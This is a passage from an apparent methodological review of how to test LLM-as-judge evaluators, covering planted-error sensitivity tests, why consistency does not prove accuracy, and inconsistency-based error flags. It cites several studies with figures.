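Sensitivity also depends on the information the judge receives. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files, and scored judges by the share of faulty records they flagged minus the share of the correct originals they flagged.

When six open models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. A team that had tested only faulty records might have reported that its judges caught more than half of the errors, even though they could not tell the two groups apart. In many cases the correct and faulty records had the same final answer, so no judge could have distinguished them from that answer alone. When the models saw the full record, including the data returned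 by the patient database, they flagged 6% of the correct records, and the share of faulty records they flagged was 75 percentage points higher.

Even then, the difference was only 45 points for laboratory values the agent had misreported, compared with 83 to 93 points for wrong patients, doses, units and codes. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a record safe, and in nine, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the file. FBI's judges also sometimes described a flaw without lowering the score. A tester should read some of the judge's explanations to see whether it missed an error or found it and dismissed it, because a clearer instruction may help with dismissed errors but is less likely to help with missed ones.

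Conceptual errors may be harder for judges to detect than slips. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, changed one digit in 60 correct solutions and misstated a rule or formula in another 60. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the misstated rules or formulas as errors.

### Running the test

1. **Choose the errors.** They should be ones that matter for the construct, and preferably ones that the systems under test really make. It helps to include omissions, since a judge that spots a false statement may not notice a missing one.
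2. **Plant one error per answer.** The original should be sound, because a pass-or-fail judge can't fail an answer twice. Where possible, a script should make the edit. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) replaced every occurrence of a correct result with the same slightly wrong number, for instance one with two digits swapped. The solution then still agrees with itself, so the judge can't find the error just by looking for a mismatch.
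3. **Write harmless edits too.** They should come from the same answers and the same script or model, and change the text by a similar amount. Otherwise the judge may be reacting to the rewriting.
4. **Check the edits.** A script can confirm that the text changed as intended. Unless the edit is wrong by construction, two or three people should also confirm the direction without knowing which version is the original.
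5. **Set the noise tolerance.** The judge scores the originals again and scores half of the harmless edits. The tolerance is the smallest drop that no more than 5% of these comparisons exceed. Only a larger drop counts as a detection.
6. **Run the judge as in deployment.** A pointwise judge should see the original and edited versions in separate sessions, and a pairwise judge should see them in both orders.
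7. **Report the results by type of error.** The report should give the detection rate, the rate of equally large drops on the other half of the harmless edits, and any changes in the wrong direction. The formal R counts any change of verdict, even when a worse answer gets a better one.

Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 10 and the tolerance is one point. If the score falls by two or more points for 62 of 100 planted errors and 4 of 100 harmless edits, sensitivity is 0.62 and the excess over the rate for harmless edits is 58 percentage points.

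The 95% margin of error on the detection rate is at most about ±10 percentage points with 100 edits of one type, and ±14 with 50. A reasonable plan is 50 to 100 usable edits per type and at least 100 harmless ones for reporting. Edits of the same answer are not independent, so using more answers is better than editing each one many times. Testers should also expect to discard some edits. In the study of overstated claims, only 96 of 190 harmless edits were kept, mainly because the annotators could not agree on whether added wording was harmless.

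That study also shows that letting a model approve the edits is risky, because the test then keeps only errors that a model can already detect. In an early version, a language model had to confirm that each edit made the claim broader. It rejected all 12 strengthening edits that the researchers had already verified, identifying the change each time but judging it unimportant.

Faulty edits can also produce a convincing false result. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had language models write wrong answers in Turkish, but a length limit cut many of them to a few words. One judge chose the correct answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500, and disappeared when Ballı fixed the limit. Ballı had found the fault only by reading the answers, and so recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items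 per condition before calculating anything.

### Planted and natural errors

A judge that detects planted errors may still miss the ones that AI systems make on their own. A planted error is usually a single false detail in an otherwise sound answer and may clash with the text around it, whereas a natural error can run through a whole argument. A natural error may also reflect a misconception built into the judge as well, in which case the judge is unlikely to flag it. The test can also underestimate the judge, since a planted error such as a number that is off by one may be harder to spot than the blunders of a weak model.

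There is some evidence that planted errors can at least be used to rank judges, but the value of the ranking depends heavily on which edits are used. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges on SANE's generated tests and found a correlation of 0.85 with the judges' ranking on a human-labelled set of summaries. For tests from the Judge Reliability Harness, the correlation was only 0.10.

Natural errors may also be much rarer than planted ones, in which case a larger share of the judge's warnings would be wrong. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of the agents' records contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% did.

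## What high consistency says about accuracy

A judge that always picks the worse answer can be as consistent as one that always picks the better answer, so consistency alone cannot show how accurate a judge is. In practice, though, more consistent judges are often more accurate, and a tester needs to know why that pattern occurs and when it is likely to fail.

### The mirror argument

Take any pairwise judge and add a step that reverses its choices. Whenever the original prefers X to Y, this mirror judge prefers Y to X, and ties stay ties. None of the consistency checks can tell the two apart:

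| Check | Effect of reversing every verdict |
|---|---|
| Test-retest stability | Two runs that agreed still agree, and two that differed still differ |
| Order swap | The same pairs flip, and a 60% win rate for the first position becomes 40%, which is equally far from one half |
| Invariance test | The same edits change the verdict |
| Transitivity | A ranking turns upside down but is still a ranking, and a cycle runs the other way round |
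| Discrimination | The tie rate and the entropy stay the same |

Reversing every one of a judge's verdicts leaves its consistency unchanged. If one answer in each pair is better and the judge never calls a tie, the reversal changes its accuracy from a to 1 − a. A formula that estimated accuracy from consistency checks would therefore give the same number to a judge that is right 90% of the time and to its reversed version, which is right 10% of the time.

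Counting how often a harmful edit changes the verdict doesn't distinguish a judge from its mirror image either. In Chen and colleagues' profile, sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes in any direction, so the two judges have the same R as well as the same S. Only the direction of the change distinguishes them. A tester who has planted an error knows which version is worse and can see that the mirror judge prefers it.

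Flips do put limits on accuracy, but the limits are symmetrical. Without ties, every pair that flips produces one right verdict and one wrong one. The verdicts on the remaining pairs could all be right or all be wrong. For a flip rate F, that gives

F/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − F/2

A lower flip rate raises the maximum accuracy a judge could have and lowers the minimum. A judge with a flip rate of 30% has an accuracy between 15% and 85%. At a flip rate of 2%, the range is 1% to 99%, and a judge that never flips can have any accuracy.

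### A judge that prefers the longer answer

A program that picks the answer with more words passes these consistency tests. It returns the same verdict on every run, whichever answer comes first. It ignores the instruction, so rewording the instruction has no effect, and changing the layout doesn't change the word count. It ranks answers by a number, so it never produces a cycle. It rarely returns a tie, but it always does for two identical answers, so it also passes the clone test.

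This program would also pass some sensitivity tests. If a tester deletes a needed warning from medical advice, the answer gets shorter, so the program correctly picks the original. It would miss the error if the tester substituted a wrong date, because the word count would stay the same.

An invariance test that adds harmless padding would show that the program relies on length, if the tester thinks to vary length. Length is an obvious property to test, but a judge could rely on another that nobody has thought to vary.

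The program's accuracy depends entirely on the items. Chen and colleagues found that the better answer was the longer one in 40.3% of pairs in RewardBench, a popular set of answer pairs with a labelled winner. The program always picks the longer answer, so it would be right 40.3% of the time. A program that always picks the shorter answer would be equally consistent and right 59.7% of the time.

To keep judges from scoring higher by preferring long answers, RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, according to Chen and colleagues. The requirement can't have held for every pair, given the 40.3%, but it was enough to let judges score higher by preferring short answers.

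### How far surface features go

Length is only one of the features a judge could use without understanding an answer. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and the number of hedging words, then tested how often they picked the labelled winner of a pair. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Pairs | Winner predicted from surface features |
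|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

(The paper speaks of five public label sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and so has no figure for pairs.)

These predictors can't distinguish true statements from false ones, but a fixed rule of this kind can be perfectly stable and more accurate than guessing. If a stable judge agrees with 65% of the MT-Bench votes, the relevant baseline is 67.4%, and its agreement is not yet evidence that it understands the answers.

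The figures don't prove that the labels are bad. A well-organised answer may be better, and people may have voted for it for that reason. The predictors also learned from the labels which features to reward, whereas somebody without labels could easily reward the wrong ones, as the RewardBench result shows. The predictors transferred poorly between sets. In the only two cases where a predictor trained on one set could be tested on another, chance-corrected agreement was 0.16 and 0.11, compared with 0.35 for a predictor trained and tested on MT-Bench.

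RM-Bench came closest to 50%. It includes every answer at three levels of style and compares across the levels, so style is of little use in identifying the correct answer.

### Two stable judges and nine annotators

Real language models can also have high stability and low accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small GPT-2 model wrote three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times with a shared rubric.

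| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more stable, but its scores correlated less with the human scores. Which of the two correlations is higher is uncertain, because their 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49), but the gap between stability and agreement with humans is far too large to be chance. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain that gap either, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, which is unusually high for open-ended answers.

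The experiment gives little evidence of how common such judges are. Both models are small and old. GPT-2 also writes very poorly, so its answers may have varied less in quality than those most judges score, which would lower correlations.

Scores this stable leave almost no random error to blame, so the disagreement must come from stable errors, meaning mistakes that a judge repeats every time. They have several likely sources:

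- Surface cues: the judge responds to length, position or formatting. Some of the steadiest judges that Norman and colleagues tested were also among the most biased towards a position. Length was not the main problem for Tiwari's judges, since controlling for it moved the correlations only to 0.265 and 0.364.
- Missing knowledge: a judge that can't solve a problem may accept the same wrong solution on every run. On the mathematics questions, Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.026, while Qwen's was 0.506 with the same rubric.
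- Misread criteria: the judge applies a different question from the one its users had in mind, like the factuality judge that counted reports of a teammate's error as hallucinations.
- Shared training: models learn from overlapping data and sometimes from each other's outputs, so several judges can have the same blind spot.

### Assuming that the judge beats chance

An obvious way to rule out the mirror judge is to assume that the real one is right more often than not. Suppose also that a judge has the same probability a of being right on every pair, and that its errors are independent from run to run. Two runs then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

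agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two runs agree on 82% of pairs, the judge's accuracy is either 90% or 10%, because reversing every verdict would leave the agreement rate unchanged. If we assume the judge beats chance, its accuracy is 90%.

The calculation fails badly when a judge makes stable errors. The four small models that Shaik and colleagues tested repeated every verdict when the order stayed the same, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 100%, but they matched fewer than 70% of the JudgeBench reference verdicts. If stable errors are possible, the assumption that a judge beats chance implies only that its accuracy is above 50%.

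*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final 92 pairs include only judgments they made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with 77% of the labels. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

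With 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The labels are also a weaker standard than a known answer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

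Accuracy below 50% is quite likely on some material. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a labelled test for judges, the wrong answer is deliberately the more attractive one. A judge that relies on surface appeal will choose the wrong answer most of the time there, and will do so consistently. A judge can also beat chance over a whole test set but fall below it on one topic, so assuming that it beats chance overall is not enough for someone who cares about that topic.

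### Assuming that judges err independently

Several judges can provide information that one can't, if they make different mistakes. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979 to estimate the error rates of observers, such as doctors, when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. It starts with a rough guess at the correct verdicts, usually the majority vote. It then estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

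A simple case shows why this can work. Three judges choose between two answers, each answer is equally likely to be correct, and the judges' errors are independent. If judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, then

2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs of judges, which makes three equations with three unknowns. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

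(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so judge 1 has an accuracy of 90% or 10%. If it is 90%, the others have accuracies of 80% and 70%. The mirror problem remains, because reversing all three judges leaves their agreement unchanged, but now it is enough to assume that one of them beats chance.

The method's weak point is its assumption that judges' errors are independent. For example, three judges might share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 25% of items, and each be right on 95% of the rest, with independent errors. Each pair would then agree on about 93% of items. Because the method treats agreement as evidence of skill, it would estimate each judge's accuracy at 96%, when it is actually 71%.

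Tiwari's two judges show how strongly judges' errors can be related. If the average human score measured quality perfectly and the judges' errors were unrelated, the correlation between the judges would be the product of their correlations with that score, 0.275 × 0.340, or about 0.09. The actual correlation was 0.531. Without the human scores, someone who assumed that the judges were equally good and had independent errors would estimate each judge's correlation with quality as the square root of 0.531, or 0.73.

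Part of the excess could be something real that both models noticed and all nine annotators missed, but shared mistakes are the more plausible explanation. Choosing models from different developers should reduce these mistakes, but it is hard to measure how many remain without labels that distinguish agreement on a mistake from agreement on the truth.

### Why consistent judges are often more accurate

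The mirror argument shows that a consistent judge could systematically prefer bad answers, but not how common such judges are. Few developers would release one. A capable model can often work out which answer is correct, and will then reach the same verdict regardless of the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. Consistency could therefore be useful evidence of accuracy among ordinary models, though not proof.

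*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* offers the best evidence for this. It compares 13 models' scores on SAGE, its label-free test suite, with their error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar and on RewardBench 2. The comparison uses rank correlations, so 1 would mean that ranking the models by inconsistency gives the same order as ranking them by error rate.

| Measure of inconsistency | LLMBar errors | RewardBench 2 errors |
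|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| Verdicts to change before a ranking fits | 0.791 | 0.879 |

The LLMBar result is more impressive, because a judge that was consistent only because it favored superficially appealing answers would have done badly there. The RewardBench 2 comparison is less independent, since it used 599 of SAGE's own questions. The two rows count as roughly one result, because SAGE's second measure mostly repeats the flip rate.

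With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.94. Nine of the 13 come from three families (Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek), so the real uncertainty is larger.

General capability may explain most of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. If capability correlated at 0.9 with each of them, they would correlate at 0.81 with no other connection. By measuring consistency, a team would then mainly learn that Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, which it could learn from any public leaderboard. Teams usually choose between models of similar strength, or between two prompts for the same model, and a correlation across very unequal models is weak evidence that consistency predicts accuracy in those cases.

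Surprisingly, SAGE also found that Qwen3 4B flipped less often than Qwen3 30B on both the easy and the hard questions, and less often than GPT-5-Chat. It may be the best judge of the three, but a team should want other evidence before choosing so small a model.

The correlation also comes from models that nobody had tuned to do well on SAGE. Once a team chooses prompts or trains judges to reduce flips, it may reduce them in ways unrelated to accuracy. Turning off random sampling makes almost any judge repeat itself, but it did not make the judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested more accurate. Telling a judge to prefer the longer answer whenever it is unsure would probably reduce its flip rate too.

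*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* concludes that most fine-tuned judges "make better judgments", on the evidence that additional training lowered their inconsistency. For example, the flip rate fell from 0.815 to 0.528 for M-Prometheus 7B and from 0.573 to 0.440 for a Skywork judge. These judges did become more consistent, but a correlation between consistency and accuracy across ready-made models doesn't show that making one judge more consistent makes it more accurate. Training raised the flip rate of another judge, JudgeLRM 3B, by 10%, which the paper attributes to biases in the training data. If training data can pass on biases, it can also pass on stable ones, which would lower the flip rate.

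### What the SANE result supports

Ludwick and Hsiao found a correlation of 0.85 between SANE's ranking of 11 judges and a ranking from the human labels in FaithBench, a set of 777 examples. This correlation may look like further evidence for consistency.

SANE's result supports testing for sensitivity and invariance together, with tests that suit the construct. Its tests include edits that should move the score in a known direction, and a mirror judge would fail those tests. The main analysis also left out repeated identical requests.

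The Judge Reliability Harness relies more on edits that should not affect the judgment, so it comes closer to testing consistency alone. Its correlation with the human labels was only 0.10, and it gave similarly high pass rates to judges whose FaithBench results differed substantially. This fits the mirror argument, but the evidence is weak. With only 11 judges, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The comparison also used 55 valid tests from the harness and 165 from SANE, so some of the difference may come from the number of tests rather than their content.

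### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker raise the opposite concern, that consistency scores can make a good judge look bad. Most flips occur when the answers are similar in quality, and those comparisons matter least when ranking many texts.

The argument uses the Bradley-Terry model. If text X is stronger than text Y by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by Δ. When Δ is 0.1, X should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for Y is hardly surprising. When Δ is 3, X should win 95.3% of the time, and a verdict for Y counts 30 times as heavily against the ranking as it does when Δ is 0.1, whereas a flip rate gives the verdict for Y the same weight in both cases.

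The first test of this used simulated judges that all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less well than those that erred on close ones. A judge that gets distant pairs right and settles close ones by length is therefore much better at ranking than one that does the reverse, even if both agree with people equally often overall.

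The real data came from the six judges that had compared school texts and student essays. For each judge and collection, Brocai and Becker measured how often the verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, and how well the judge's final ranking matched the human one. They then correlated these two measures across the 12 combinations of judge and collection.

| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Corrected p-value |
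|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Closest quarter | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Most distant quarter | 0.897 | 0.001 |

Consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking accuracy well, while consistency on close pairs predicted it poorly. The result for distant pairs also holds within each collection, with correlations of about 0.8 for the school texts and 0.99 for the essays. However, the evidence is limited to twelve results from six models, and both collections come from education.

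This helps reconcile the weak overall correlation with SAGE's strong one. SAGE used its easy questions for the LLMBar comparison, and the six answers to each question come from models of very different ability, so many of the pairs were distant. Brocai and Becker identified distant pairs from human ratings. A team without gold labels can instead create them in a similar way to SAGE, by collecting answers from one strong and one very weak model, and then measure how often the judge flips. A judge that often flips on these pairs has a serious problem.

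A judge that passes this stricter check can still be consistently wrong. On the essays, Ministral 3 14B kept its verdict on 94% of the most distant pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.69 with the human ranking. Close pairs also matter when a judge has to choose the best of several answers from the same model or rank leading systems that are nearly equal, because almost every comparison is then close. A high flip rate on these pairs means that the judge often can't do the job.

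## Using inconsistency to flag individual errors

A team that doesn't know how accurate its judge is may still want to know which verdicts to check first. An obvious choice is to flag those that change when the team repeats the request, swaps the order of the answers or rewords the prompt. How well this works depends on how often the flagged verdicts are wrong and what share of all errors the flags catch.

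### What a flip can catch

Suppose a judge compares pairs in both orders and never calls a tie. Half of its verdicts on the pairs that flip are then wrong, however good the judge is. If F is the flip rate and e is the judge's error rate averaged over both orders, then

share of errors caught = F / (2e)

*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports how JEV judged 350 pairs from JudgeBench in both orders. JEV made 75 errors in the first order. It changed its verdict on 39 pairs when the order was reversed, was right in both orders on 259, and was wrong in both on the remaining 52.

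| | Pairs | Wrong in the first order | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flipped | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| Verdict stayed the same | 311 | 52 | 17% |

Checking the 11% of pairs that flipped would catch 31% of JEV's errors and miss the other 69%. Checking the same number of pairs at random would catch about 11% of the errors on average.

The flag is much less useful for GPT-6 Astra, which made 24 errors on the same pairs but flipped on only three pairs. At least 21 of its errors therefore occurred without a flip. It made 68% fewer errors than JEV but had 92% fewer flips.

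In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label how one sentence relates to another, then label it again with the options reordered. On two tasks with three options, 54% and 51% of the verdicts that changed had first been wrong, meaning that they differed from the most common human label. These rates were 1.62 and 2.81 times the models' overall error rates. On an easier task with two options, the ratio was 5.36 because the models made fewer errors overall, but still only about half of the changed verdicts had been wrong.

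Most warning signs vary in strength. For example, a judge that splits 6 to 4 over ten runs gives a stronger warning than one that splits 9 to 1. Researchers usually rate a warning score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

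In selective review, people check the items with the highest warning scores and the team accepts the AI judge's verdicts on the rest. The error rate among those accepted verdicts measures the benefit of the review.

### Errors that do not waver

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted how many errors a filter based on inconsistency misses. Despite the title, their models answered finance questions rather than judging answers, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

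GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contained multiple-choice exam questions, and the fourth, FinQA, asked for calculations from financial tables. The researchers edited each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and made three variants for each type of edit. Each observation consists of four answers, one to the original question and three to the variants from one type of edit.

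| | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| Consistent | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Errors were almost six times as common among inconsistent observations as among consistent ones. Reviewing the inconsistent tenth of the data would catch 40% of the errors. The remaining errors were in consistent observations, where the error rate was 5.8%, compared with 8.7% overall. As a yes-or-no flag for errors, inconsistency has an AUROC of 0.66.

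Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of these consistent errors were identical across all variants. They conclude that the errors reflect fixed preferences, which neither further sampling nor a stricter threshold would remove. Their data support a weaker claim. The consistency score for multiple-choice questions is

1 − H / log 4

where H is the entropy of the four answers. The score is 1 if all four match and 0.59 if one differs, with nothing in between. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore gives the same result on these questions, and a consistent error always means four identical answers. The three multiple-choice sets had 942 consistent errors, exactly the number that the paper counts as identical. The remaining 271 match the number from FinQA. The 77.7% is thus probably just the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions.

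Four matching answers are also weak evidence that a model has a fixed preference. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time has a 41% chance of giving it four times in a row, so more runs would expose some of these errors.

The share of errors the flag caught ranged from 52% on the easiest exam to 17% on FinQA, although FinQA's free-form answers may have needed a different consistency score. A team therefore can't assume a catch rate from one kind of material will hold for another.

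*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used many more runs. Fifty-three members of a graduate computing course collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, on difficult science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics. Again, the models were answering questions rather than judging. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. The correlation between this share and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and test.

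Agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models, on the science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its error rate across all cases was 52%, so selecting for high agreement helped very little. Selection helped more for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its error rate was then 42% overall and 28% in cases with high agreement.

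In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer without random sampling is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing. A detector that measured the variation among answers separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because the sampled answers for a self-consistent error don't vary in meaning, so those for a right answer can't vary less.

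On a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Flags based on inconsistency would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, which fits the difference between JEV and GPT-6.

### SCUR, a risk score for panels of judges

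Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a warning score specifically for AI judges. Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk, or SCUR, ranks the majority verdicts of a panel by how likely they are to be wrong, without using gold labels. It starts with a statistical model that predicts each judge's preference on an item from the other judges' preferences, the judge's general tendencies and the average effect of changes such as a swapped order. It then computes three signals:

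- Ambiguity (U) is high when the panel's predicted preference is close to even.
- Mismatch (C) is high when the judges' own probabilities differ from the predictions based on the rest of the panel, or when the judges are individually unsure.
- Sensitivity (S) is high when swapping the answers or changing the rubric should shift the preference a lot.

SCUR converts each signal to a percentile z among unlabelled reference items, and combines the three:

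SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U) × (1 − z_C) × (1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

For example, three of five judges chose the wrong answer on an item from LLMBar. The item's three signals had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a score of 0.794. One extreme signal is enough for a high score. On a pair of chatbot answers, every judge chose the wrong one. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable (0.652 and 0.482), but sensitivity was at the top of its range, which raised the score to 0.967.

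SCUR computes the sensitivity signal by taking an item's estimated preference and applying the average effect of each change, rather than by recording whether the verdict on that item changed. It is therefore largest for close items and partly repeats the first signal.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks with gold labels. The table includes the share of errors a team would catch by reviewing the riskier half of the items, calculated from their error rates.

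| Benchmark | AUROC | Panel's error rate | Error rate in the safer half | Errors in the riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.70 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 72% |
| HaluEval | 0.73 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 80% |
| MMLU | 0.79 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 86% |
| LLMBar | 0.65 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 68% |
| LLMEval² | 0.63 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 62% |

(HaluEval and MMLU had no swapped or reworded requests, so SCUR used only the first two signals there. The test set for LLMEval² had only 40 items, which makes its figures very uncertain.)

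A random half would contain 50% of the errors, so the ranking is useful. However, a simpler baseline provides much of the same benefit by averaging the judges' probabilities and flagging the items where the average is closest to 0.5. Its mean AUROC over the five benchmarks was 0.673, compared with 0.702 for SCUR, and the two differed by less than 0.01 on HaluEval and MMLU. Flagging items only by how the votes split did worse, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.74.

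SCUR's advantage is clearer when the votes can't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In one test, Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts only among items on which the same judges had voted the same way, so vote counts had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The simple average reached 0.610 and SCUR reached 0.693, which shows that unanimous panels still differ in ways that help predict errors.

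SCUR did hardly better than guessing (AUROC 0.539) on LLMBar items where the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 0.8. When the whole panel favors one of LLMBar's deliberately attractive wrong answers, SCUR has little to detect.

SCUR also needs the probabilities that each judge assigns to A and B, which not every provider returns. Its score only ranks verdicts, so a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of error. A team needs labels to guarantee a maximum error rate among the accepted verdicts. For example, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set the level of uncertainty above which a judge should decline to give a verdict.

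### Disagreement with a second model

Even if a judge repeats its own errors, a different model might disagree with it. This works better when the second model is the stronger of the two. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs. These disagreements would flag 60 of JEV's 75 errors if JEV were the main judge, but only 9 of GPT-6's 24 errors if GPT-6 were, along with 60 false alarms. The two judges shared the other 15 errors, which are a fifth of JEV's total but most of GPT-6's.

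Studies of question answering seem to conflict on how often models share errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46 science questions. Both were wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, about twice as many as expected by chance.

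These results are compatible because they use different denominators. Tan and colleagues started from all the consistent errors of one model, while Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The questions also differed, since Ding's had only three wrong options and a few may have had faulty answer keys. A second model can therefore catch many errors, but its agreement is weak evidence that a verdict on a hard item is right. In the finance study, both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45.

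Judges that use a rubric can also share errors because of its wording. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that other AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. One explanation the paper considers is that the wording of a criterion can point clearly to one verdict when the human label is another, so any judge that follows the wording will make the same mistake.

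Some studies nevertheless assume that a verdict is correct if enough judges agree on it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs on 600 items. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its gold label, and people resolved only the remaining 47. The judges were given the correct answer, so shared errors were probably rare. But any error shared by at least 90% of the designs would become the gold label, and a design that judged the item correctly would be marked wrong.

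### Prediction sets

Gupta and Kumar propose a different warning sign for judges that score from 1 to 5. They report a set of plausible scores for each item instead of a single score, and treat a wide set as a sign that the judge may be unreliable on that item.

Split conformal prediction needs human scores. For each judge and criterion, Gupta and Kumar measured the distance between the judge's scores and the human scores on a calibration sample. They then found a distance q such that about 90% of the judge's scores were within q of the human score. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every score within q of the judge's score. Over many summaries, at least 90% of the sets should include the human score, and their results met this target.

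The width of the set says much less about the individual summary. If q is 2, the possible sets are:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Width | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If a judge gives two summaries the same score, their sets have the same width, even if one summary is easy to assess and the other is very hard. A score of 5 gets a narrower set than a score of 3 only because the scale ends at 5.

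Gupta and Kumar report a correlation of 0.576 between set width and the judge's actual error, over 1,918 scores from four judges and four criteria. Most of this correlation comes from pooling the criteria. Within each criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance, an average of 0.16. A criterion on which the judges make large errors gets a large q, and therefore wide sets, so the method itself produces part of the pooled correlation.

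Even the four lower figures combine judges with different values of q. For one judge and one criterion, a set's width can vary only with the score. The published correlations at this level range from −0.03 to 0.18 for coherence and from 0.08 to 0.65 for consistency. The 0.65, for Qwen 2.5 72B, may reflect a real pattern, but it could be found from the judge's score alone. For instance, if people gave nearly every summary a 5, a judge's score of 3 would be further from the human score and nearer the middle of the scale, where sets are widest.

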